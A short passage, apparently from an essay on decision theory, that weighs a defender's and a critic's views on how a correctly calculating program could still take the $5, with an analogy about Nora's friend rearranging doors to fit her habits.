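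A defender can reply that every approach requires a strange assumption here, and that it is easier to imagine that the program wasn't built to get the most money than that it was, calculates correctly, and still takes the $5. That may be so, but the critic objects that a world chosen for its plausible programmers can have the wrong amount of money in it. Nora's friend made the same mistake when he changed the doors to fit her habits. To give good advice, the program would have to consider worlds where the code is different but the $5 is still on the right, and the idea that code depends on policy doesn't guarantee that it will.
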